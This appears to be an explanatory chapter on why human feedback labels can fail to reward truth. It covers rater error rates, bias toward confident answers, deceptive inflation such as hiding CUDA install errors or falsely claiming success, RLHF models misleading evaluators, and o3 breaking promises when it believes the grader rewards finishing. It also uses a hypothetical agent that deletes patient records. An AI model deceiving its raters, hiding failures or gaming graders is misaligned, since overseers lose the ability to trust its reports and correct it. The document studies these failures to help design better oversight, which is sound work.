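Two research projects deliberately asked raters a narrower question. OpenAI's WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) searched the web and attached references to its answers, so that raters could judge accuracy without doing difficult and subjective research themselves. DeepMind's GopherCite (Menick et al., 2022) backed its answers with word-for-word quotations. Raters judged separately whether an answer was a plausible reply to the question and whether the quotation supported it.

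A rater can often tell whether a quotation supports a sentence just by reading the two together, so asking about support should produce more reliable labels than asking whether the sentence is true. But the label then measures support rather than truth. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan, which supports the answer even though the answer is false. Menick and colleagues concluded that not every claim supported by evidence is true.

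The sentence about the last boat has the same problem, because its source is wrong. A source can also be right but unrepresentative. Nakano and colleagues warned that a more capable system might pick sources that people find convincing even if those sources do not fairly reflect the evidence. Raters who reward an answer only for having support from its sources will reward this kind of selection too.

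"Supported" is still a useful label if the developer records it under that name. A chatbot that invents references has a different fault from one that relies on an outdated timetable, and a developer who knows which fault the chatbot has can fix it.

### Confident answers hide errors

A rater's general impression can affect the label even when the instructions are clear. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowdworkers to look for several kinds of error in AI-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They told the crowdworkers to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and to judge factual accuracy regardless of the request.

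To check that crowdworkers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer that a model had written for a different prompt. This made the answer irrelevant but did not change whether its facts were true. The crowdworkers correctly rated these answers as less relevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression of an answer and then expect a bad one to contain errors. Some of the "factual error" labels therefore seem to have reflected little more than a low overall opinion of the answer.

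In another experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to write authoritatively or cautiously. They then carefully checked a sample of the answers themselves. The table shows the percentage of answers in which each group found a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
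| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers missed many errors in every style, but they missed the most in assertive answers. Judged by their labels alone, assertive answers were the most accurate of the three styles, but the researchers found them the least accurate. Cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers checked 300 answers across five styles, about 60 per style, so changing a few verdicts would noticeably change the percentages. They also knew what they expected to find. Still, neither problem could easily explain a gap as large as the one between 2.2 and 24.6 per cent. The error rates come from models available in 2023, so readers can infer little from them about current chatbots.

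Assertive answers also tended to get higher scores for overall quality, with a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues noticed that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. The models differed in other ways too, so a proper test would compare the same model trained with and without RLHF.

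### How often raters are right

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested raters on 1,918 sentences from answers Gemini gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. The researchers, at Google DeepMind, recruited 475 raters through the online platform Prolific and screened them for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. The raters could research each sentence online and completed about 25 an hour.

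For each sentence, raters could choose "Inaccurate", "Unsupported", "Disputed" or "Accurate". They could also mark a sentence as not needing a source, or say they could not confidently assess it. These options separate several meanings that a single tag would combine.

The researchers then merged most of the categories for scoring. Every category except "Accurate" became "Inaccurate", including the one for sentences that needed no source. "Can't confidently assess" always counted as an error, so a rater who admitted to not knowing scored worse than one who guessed correctly.

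This scoring would mark a careful rater wrong for labelling "Dogs travel free" as "Unsupported", because it would count that label as a judgement that the sentence was false. The instructions defined a claim as accurate if no reputable evidence contradicted it, so "Accurate" would be the right label. But a rater who had found no source could reasonably choose "Unsupported". Jain and colleagues do not report how many errors arose this way, so their accuracy figures combine factual mistakes with different readings of the categories.

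Individual raters matched the gold label 75.1 per cent of the time. Each sentence had about five and a half ratings on average, and the majority verdict was right 80.6 per cent of the time, although the figure in an appendix to the same study is 84.7 per cent. An AI rater built from Gemini 1.5 Pro, with web search, was right 87.7 per cent of the time.

The AI rater was much less accurate when its confidence was low. The researchers ran it 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted outputs, and took the most common verdict. They measured confidence as the share of outputs that agreed with this verdict. On the 280 sentences where at most 62 per cent of the outputs agreed, the AI was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, while the human raters' majority verdict was right 71.3 per cent of the time.

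Using human verdicts for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent. When the human raters could also see evidence the AI had collected, their majority verdict was right on 84.5 per cent of the 280 sentences, and combined accuracy rose to 91.3 per cent. That increase is about 37 more correct verdicts out of 1,918. The researchers chose the 62 per cent cut-off using the same sentences they reported results on, so a combination like this might do slightly worse on new ones.

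### Why most "inaccurate" labels can be wrong

A rater who is right 75 per cent of the time can still be wrong about most of the sentences they mark as inaccurate when false sentences are rare. Jain and colleagues do not give the share of false sentences in their data, so suppose that 100 out of 1,000 are false, and that raters are right 75 per cent of the time on both true and false sentences.

| | Marked "inaccurate" | Marked "accurate" |
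|---|---|---|
| 100 false sentences | 75 | 25 |
| 900 true sentences | 225 | 675 |
| Total | 300 | 700 |
| Share of these labels that are correct | 25% | 96% |

The raters catch three-quarters of the false sentences, but they also wrongly flag a quarter of the true ones, which are nine times as common. So only 75 of the 300 "inaccurate" labels are correct.

Ninety per cent of the sentences were true, so an "accurate" label raises the chance that a sentence is true by only six percentage points, to 96 per cent. A rater who marked every sentence as accurate without reading it would be right 90 per cent of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a rater finds errors.

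Better raters make "inaccurate" labels more reliable, but many would still be wrong. If raters were right 91.3 per cent of the time on both accurate and inaccurate sentences, matching the best combination in the DeepMind study, only 54 per cent of their "inaccurate" labels would be correct.

Asking more people about the flagged sentences helps more. In the example, a false sentence is three times as likely as a true one to be flagged (75 per cent against 25 per cent), so each independent flag triples the odds that the sentence is false. The odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 3 to 9 after one flag, 9 to 9 after two, and 27 to 9 after three. A sentence that all three raters flag is therefore false 75 per cent of the time.

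As with Condorcet's majorities, combining several raters' judgments doesn't help when they all make the same mistake. Three people who search the ferry company's website and find nothing about dogs will all flag the sentence as inaccurate, even though it is true.

Raters may also be better at recognising true sentences than at finding false ones. If they catch only 20 of the 100 false sentences and wrongly flag 18 of the 900 true ones, 53 per cent of their "inaccurate" labels are correct, but 80 false sentences pass as accurate. A sentence labelled "accurate" then has a 92 per cent chance of being true, up from 90 per cent before labelling. Raters like Hosking's crowdworkers, who reported far fewer errors than the researchers found, could produce labels like these.

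### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

The AI rater in the DeepMind study divided a sentence into separate claims, searched for each one, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave an overall verdict with a level of confidence. To test which of these parts would help people, Jain and colleagues showed different combinations to different groups of about 72 raters each.

The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences where the AI was least sure. The 45 per cent in the final column for the AI's wrong verdicts is an estimate calculated from the other published figures.

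| What raters saw | Overall | When the AI's verdict was right | When the AI's verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus the AI's reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

Raters who saw the verdict and reasoning did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. Since the AI was wrong on about 40 per cent of these sentences, the losses cancelled out most of the gains. Raters saw warnings in several places on the screen that the information could be misleading, but many still followed it.

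Quotations improved raters' accuracy when the AI was right and didn't reduce it when the AI was wrong. A rater who sees only quotations has to decide what they imply instead of copying the AI's verdict. For instance, the AI might find both ferry timetables and wrongly trust the older one, but the rater can notice the dates and reach a different conclusion. Jain and colleagues suggest that the evidence may often have been sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

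Two other kinds of help made little difference. Search results without selected quotations left accuracy at 68.7 per cent. With two AI arguments, one for each verdict, accuracy was 64.9 per cent, slightly but not significantly below that of the unaided raters. The paired arguments kept raters from relying too heavily on the AI, but they also gave them twice as much text as any other version, and the raters may have stopped reading.

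Offering raters a bonus for accuracy did not fix the problem either. Some raters could earn a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80 per cent of their labels were right. Without AI help, these raters were 68.9 per cent accurate, compared with 67.3 per cent for raters with no bonus, a difference that could be chance. The bonus did seem to help unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong, raising their accuracy from about 61 to 67 per cent. But raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still followed the AI too readily.

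Practice had a larger effect. The researchers later ran another round with people from the same pool, many of whom had more experience of checking facts by then. Without help, individual raters were right on 82.7 per cent of all the sentences, up from 75.1 per cent in the first round, and on 74.1 per cent of the 280 difficult sentences.

Quotations no longer significantly improved accuracy for these more practised raters. Showing them the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the difficult sentences to 70 per cent. They had less to gain from the AI's searches, presumably because they had become better at searching for themselves, but a wrong verdict could still mislead them.

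Practice may also explain part of the 91.3 per cent result, because people from earlier rounds could take part in that experiment. In the later round, combining the AI with practised raters gave 90.3 per cent when the raters had no help and 90.5 per cent when they saw quotations. So quotations probably account for only part of the rise from 89.3 to 91.3 per cent. A developer would need to repeat such tests as its raters gain experience, because help that improves a beginner's labels can make an experienced rater's worse.

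### The gold labels were human too

All these figures measure agreement with other people. Three raters trained in fact-checking judged each sentence, and their majority verdict became the gold label. Jain and colleagues reviewed some of these labels by hand and found them very accurate, but three trained raters can still rely on the same outdated source.

The trained raters could also only label a sentence "Accurate" or "Inaccurate", or mark it as needing no assessment. The researchers removed the sentences that needed no assessment from the test. The gold labels therefore cannot show whether an online rater was right to call a sentence unsupported or disputed.

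Errors in the gold labels matter more as raters improve. If 4 per cent of the gold labels were wrong, a rater who was always right would score 96 per cent, and one who shared the trained raters' mistakes could score higher. At 75 per cent accuracy, the online rater is probably wrong in most disagreements, but at 91.3 per cent there are only about 167 disagreements, and wrong gold labels could account for a substantial share of them. Measuring that share would require someone to check those sentences against original sources without knowing which verdict was the gold label.

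## What raters cannot check

The raters in the DeepMind study judged one sentence at a time and could look it up online. An AI agent's finished work can be much harder to check. Imagine that an agent analyses data from a drug trial and reports that the drug lowers blood pressure, but it used the wrong statistical test and misread a unit in one of 40 spreadsheets. Before it started, it deleted the records of 12 patients whose blood pressure had risen.

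A rater with no training in statistics will miss the wrong test. A statistician should notice it, but can't check 40 spreadsheets for the misread unit in 15 minutes. Neither of them can learn about the deleted patients from the report, however long they spend reading it, because the report doesn't mention them.

### Specialist questions for general raters

Until December 2024, Google's guidelines for the contractor GlobalLogic told Gemini's raters to skip a prompt if they lacked "critical expertise (e.g. coding, math)" to judge the answer. Techzine's *Google's Gemini terms force contractors to review AI responses* gives the example of a contractor with no scientific background, who could skip a niche question about cardiology.

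Under the new guidelines, Engadget reported, raters "should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." They had to rate the parts they understood and note that they did not know the subject. They could still skip a prompt if much of the information was missing or if it contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One contractor asked whether the point of skipping wasn't to pass the prompt to someone better qualified.

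Google replied that raters give feedback on style and format as well as content. A spokesperson added that the new wording should not necessarily affect Gemini's accuracy, because raters are asked to rate only the parts they understand. That is a good answer if the form has separate questions about layout and accuracy and raters can leave accuracy blank, but not if they have to choose one response overall. A rater who understands only the layout will choose a neatly laid-out answer with the wrong dose of a heart drug over a dense paragraph with the right one. The rater's note would alert a developer who reads it, but a reward model trained on the choice alone would learn to score the answer with the wrong dose higher.

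Nine months later, raters were still judging subjects they did not know. Varsha Bansal's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (2025), a report for The Guardian, describes one of GlobalLogic's more senior raters, who received several questions a day that he felt unqualified to handle. He had recently been given one on astrophysics and one on mathematics, and said he was instructed to check their accuracy, which goes further than rating the parts he understood. It is unclear whether Google has changed the rule since.

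### Minutes to rate, hours to do

Time limits can prevent even a rater who knows the subject from checking a response properly. One rater told The Guardian that her time for each task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words, sometimes more.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a November report from the evaluation organisation METR, describes models' abilities in work relevant to AI research as improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Suppose that a model succeeds about half the time at a task that would take a skilled person 27 hours. A rater with 15 minutes would have to tell the successful attempts from the failed ones in less than a hundredth of the time the skilled person needs to do the work.

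Checking a task can be much quicker than doing it. A hard sudoku may take an hour to fill in, but anybody can check the finished grid in a minute. Long tasks without such a shortcut are harder to check. If an agent spends a day searching a company's software for security flaws and reports three, a rater may be able to confirm those three quickly, but confirming that there isn't a fourth could take another day.

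### A hand that seemed to hold a ball

More time doesn't help raters when the screen doesn't show the information they need. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI used people's comparisons of video clips to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) cites this as an early case of evaluators misinterpreting what they saw.

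From one camera angle, a hand in front of a ball can look the same as a hand around it, so even careful evaluators could have been misled. OpenAI's researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, while still using the same kind of evaluator and short clips.

### Why labels can fail to favour the truth

The robot hand illustrates a more general argument:

1. A label depends only on what the rater perceives and on what the rater already believes.
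2. Training makes a model more likely to give answers that earn good labels.
3. Some wrong answers look at least as good to the rater as the right ones.
4. In those cases, the labels alone cannot teach the model to prefer the right answer.

If a right answer and a wrong one look identical, raters will choose each about half the time, and the reward model will give them the same score. But the wrong answer is often easier to produce. Suppose an agent can complete a task 60 per cent of the time, and raters give 1 point for a completed task and 0 for an admission of failure. If the agent reports honestly, it averages 0.6. If it claims success every time and raters can't tell false claims from real successes, it averages 1. Training would therefore favour claiming success every time, even though no rater preferred a false claim to a real success.

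Lang and colleagues worked out a formal version of this argument. In their model, the system knows everything that happened, but the rater sees only part of it and has to guess the rest. The rater's estimate of how good a sequence of events s was is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′)

Here O(s) is what the rater sees, such as a log file. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability the rater gives to each possible sequence of events s′ after seeing O(s), and G(s′) is how good that sequence would really be. The sum is over all possible s′. Lang and colleagues show that if the same events always produce the same view, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns G_obs, apart from a constant that makes no difference. It therefore trains the system to do what looks best to the rater.

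In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and a toolkit called CUDA. The driver installs without trouble. The agent can skip CUDA, try to install it normally, or try to install it with a command that hides error messages. The rater sees only the log, so if the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent never tried to install it or hid a failure.

Some invented values show how this goes wrong. Suppose the installation works half the time and a success is worth 3. A failure with a visible error is worth −1, and a hidden failure is worth −2 because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Skipping is worth 0. A trusting rater who finds no mention of CUDA in a log thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that the agent hid a failure, and so values the log at 0.1 × (−2) = −0.2.

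| What the agent does | Average value to the rater | Real average value |
|---|---|---|
| Skips CUDA | −0.2 | 0 |
| Installs it with errors shown | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Installs it with errors hidden | 1.4 | 0.5 |

Hiding errors looks best to the rater, because half the time the log shows a success worth 3, and the other half it shows nothing, for a loss of only 0.2. So training on this rater's labels teaches the agent to hide its errors, although showing them is worth twice as much as hiding them.

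A more suspicious rater would remove the incentive to hide errors. With these values, hiding them stops looking best once the rater thinks a hidden failure is more than 50 per cent likely. But that rater would also mark down an agent that had skipped CUDA for a good reason, because its log looks the same as one that hides a failure.

Lang and colleagues call the hidden errors *deceptive inflation*, because they make the system look better by leading the rater to overestimate it more. They also describe *overjustification*, in which a system gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. For example, an agent might fill the log with pages of detail that the user doesn't want, to prove that it did the work. They prove that when training on appearances leads to behaviour that looks best but isn't, the system must be doing at least one of these things, compared with a system whose behaviour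 is actually best but looks worse.

The proof assumes that raters choose between answers according to the Bradley–Terry formula applied to their estimates. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic because real people also make other mistakes.

A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could correct for those beliefs. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of their software examples. Standard training never found the best action, while training that took the rater's beliefs into account found it in three of the four. It failed in a version of the CUDA example. A successful installation there produces the same log whether or not the agent was ready to hide errors, so no amount of additional data could show how much the rater would mind the hiding.

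### Whether RLHF made wrong answers more convincing

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* is the best-known attempt to observe this with real people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models and had people judge the models' answers from before and after training. In one task, the model read a story of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests.

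For the story questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on votes in Chatbot Arena and the other on people's judgements of similar answers and arguments. For the programs, they used an automatic score that imitated how the students usually checked them.

| | Stories, Chatbot Arena reward | Stories, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time allowed | 3 minutes | 3 minutes | 10 minutes |
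| Rise in approval after RLHF | 9.4 points | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 40.8%, 48.2% | 42.9%, 58.5% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong answers approved, before and after | 46.7%, 70.2% | 41.0%, 65.1% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely improved. Readers choosing between two answers would be wrong 50 per cent of the time if they guessed, and those who judged the model trained with the task-specific reward were wrong more often than that.

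A lack of effort is an unlikely explanation, because evaluators earned more for correct verdicts and the students spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds, compared with 540). After training, the story model made up more believable evidence and contradicted itself less often when it defended a wrong answer. The programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test a student wrote.

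In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later disputed what caused the result. They examined the code and found that it had cut the stories off after a few hundred tokens during training. In about 86 to 88 per cent of cases, the remaining text did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models received none of the story. When the researchers repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time, and learned to argue for it.

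A follow-up experiment with the Chatbot Arena reward used a newer model that could read the whole story, let it reason before answering, and showed the story to the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. With the newer model but stories shortened as before, accuracy stayed near chance, so access to the whole story accounts for much of the improvement. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, which suggests that the original result also depended on the older model or on how it answered.

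Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the part of the study with human evaluators, and they did not retrain models with the task-specific reward or on the programming task. They found that the study's code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of answers, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs.

Wen and colleagues defend the design in a reply printed with another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They point out that widely used training software often cuts off long inputs. They also say they deliberately kept the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. The critics object that the original paper never mentioned either feature, although it presented the training as standard practice.

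The study is therefore weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF makes a model misleading, but better evidence for the argument about appearances. Neither the model nor the reward had access to the facts, so training could only make the answers more convincing. After training, people who had the full story and three minutes to read it approved more wrong answers. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the missing facts, training made the answers more accurate instead.

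### Spot checks and later consequences

One solution consistent with this argument is to check a random sample of answers much more thoroughly than usual, which changes what the rater perceives in those cases.

The agent that completes 60 per cent of its tasks shows how many checks this would take. Say it now hides every failure, and a thorough check always exposes the deception. If c is the share of tasks checked and a discovered deception costs k points, hiding a failure earns on average

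(1 − c) × 1 − c × k

An honest admission earns 0, so honesty scores better on average than deception when c, the share of tasks checked, is greater than 1/(1 + k), where k is the penalty for being caught. With a penalty of 1 point, the developer has to check more than half of the tasks. With a penalty of 9 points, checking slightly more than one in ten is enough. An ordinary comparison can't express such a penalty, so the developer would have to add it separately. A heavy penalty also does more damage when an honest agent is mistakenly penalized after a check.

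The checker also needs something the ordinary rater lacked, such as the original records behind the drug-trial report, because rereading the report would not help. Wen and colleagues warn that developers who look over a few examples can be misled just as their evaluators were. The agent must also be unable to predict which tasks will be checked, or it could learn to be honest only on those.

Developers can also wait for consequences before they assign the label. A user will discover a hidden CUDA failure as soon as they run a program that needs the toolkit. Waiting works when failures appear quickly and somebody can trace them to the answer that caused them. If a company sells a drug based on an analysis that left out 12 patients, the harm may appear years later, usually long after a user has given the analysis a thumbs-up, and in people who have never seen the report.

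### Whether honesty carries over

What a model learns from some cases also affects how it behaves in others. If raters reward honest answers in thousands of cases that they can check, the model may become honest in general, including where nobody can check. The argument about appearances doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only what a model can learn from the labels on answers that raters can't check.

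When a rater can see what happened, a model that reports what happened and a model that reports whatever the rater will accept both get good labels. Labels from these cases therefore don't distinguish the two models, which would behave differently only when the rater is absent or mistaken.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues from Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to distinguish these habits. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other's, the grader rewards honesty while the leadership wants the task finished. A model that aims only to do what its developers want should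 not become less honest after learning that the grader rewards finishing.

Each copy then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often they broke it.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

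The grader's supposed preferences changed the earlier version's results by 16 percentage points and the later version's by 78. The later version was more honest than the earlier one when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty, so a developer who tested only that case would have thought that training had improved the model.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar rise on average across 14 coding tests, though its size varied by test. They also studied a version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted its behaviour by 86 points on average, compared with 33 for the original.

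The graders in these experiments were automatic, and the o3 run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't show that human labels have the same effect. But they make it risky to assume that honesty learned in checkable cases will carry over to cases raters cannot check. Adding more kinds of checkable case may not solve the problem, since a model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward will score well on those too.

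### Which remedies address which limit

Developers have several ways to help raters, and each supplies some of what is missing.

| Remedy | Missing knowledge | Missing time | Facts absent from the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist raters | Helps most | Helps a little, since they know where to look | Doesn't help |
| Scoring criteria written by specialists | Helps where a layperson can apply them | Helps, since the rater has a list to follow | Helps only if they require evidence |
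| AI critics | Helps if the critic knows the subject | Helps | Helps only if the critic can open files or run code |
| Automatic tests | Helps once somebody has written a good test | Helps most | Helps if the test measures the missing fact |

Specialist raters are now easier to find. In *How verified doctors are bringing expert judgment to the heart of healthcare AI* (Denison, 2026), the recruitment company Prolific advertises access to more than 20,000 doctors, nurses and other health workers whose credentials it has checked. A cardiologist would catch the wrong dose that a general rater missed. But if the right dose depends on the patient's kidney function, and the conversation never mentions it, the cardiologist can only say that the AI should have asked about it.

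Specialists can also write down what a good answer must contain, as they did for HealthBench, and let others apply the list. Anyone can check whether an answer about chest pain tells the user to call an ambulance. Checking whether an answer "recommends a safe dose" still takes a specialist, unless the list gives the safe range. An answer can also meet every criterion and still contain a dangerous mistake that the specialists didn't think to list. For the drug-trial report, a useful criterion would require the agent to account for every patient in the original data. An honest account would reveal the deletions, and a checker could compare a false one with the records.

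AI critics point out possible faults for a rater to consider. In 2024, OpenAI trained a model called CriticGPT to find mistakes in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported some that did not exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports. Such a critic saves time and supplies knowledge, but it can't find a fault in a file it never sees. Later systems can examine more of a project, such as GPT-5-Codex, released in 2025, which OpenAI trained to review code by reading the rest of the project and running tests.

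More information also helps AI judges that work without a person. *ContextRL* (2026) took 30,000 wrong answers that an automatic check had accepted and asked AI judges to grade them. The more reference material the judges had, the more of the errors they caught.

AI help has its own weaknesses. Google has warned that AI judges can favour longer answers, give too much weight to grammar and formatting, and overlook incorrect or unsafe answers (Lagonsin, 2026, *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable*). They may also give higher scores to answers from related models. A developer who uses such a judge to correct raters' preference for longer answers could reinforce it. People can also follow an AI's wrong verdict, as DeepMind's fact-checkers did. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had rarely tested these forms of help on errors subtle enough to mislead people, the errors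 raters most need help with.

Automatic tests can check work far faster than people can, but they reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones. *TinyV* (2025) examined a program that marked answers to reasoning problems and found that it rejected a correct answer in about 20 per cent of attempts, on average. By the end of training, this had happened at least once for roughly half of the problems. Tests can also be too easy. Wen and colleagues used a score that gave full marks to any program that passed the two simplest tests for a problem, because their students usually wrote only two or three simple tests themselves. Training on this score produced programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. When they trained on the full set of tests instead, correctness improved and the remaining wrong programs misled people far less often.

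A test is most useful when it checks the facts directly instead of relying on the agent's account of them. For the drug trial, a short program could compare the number of patients in the analysis with the number in the original records. It would find the 12 deletions immediately, as long as somebody had thought to write it and had kept a copy of the records that the agent could not change.
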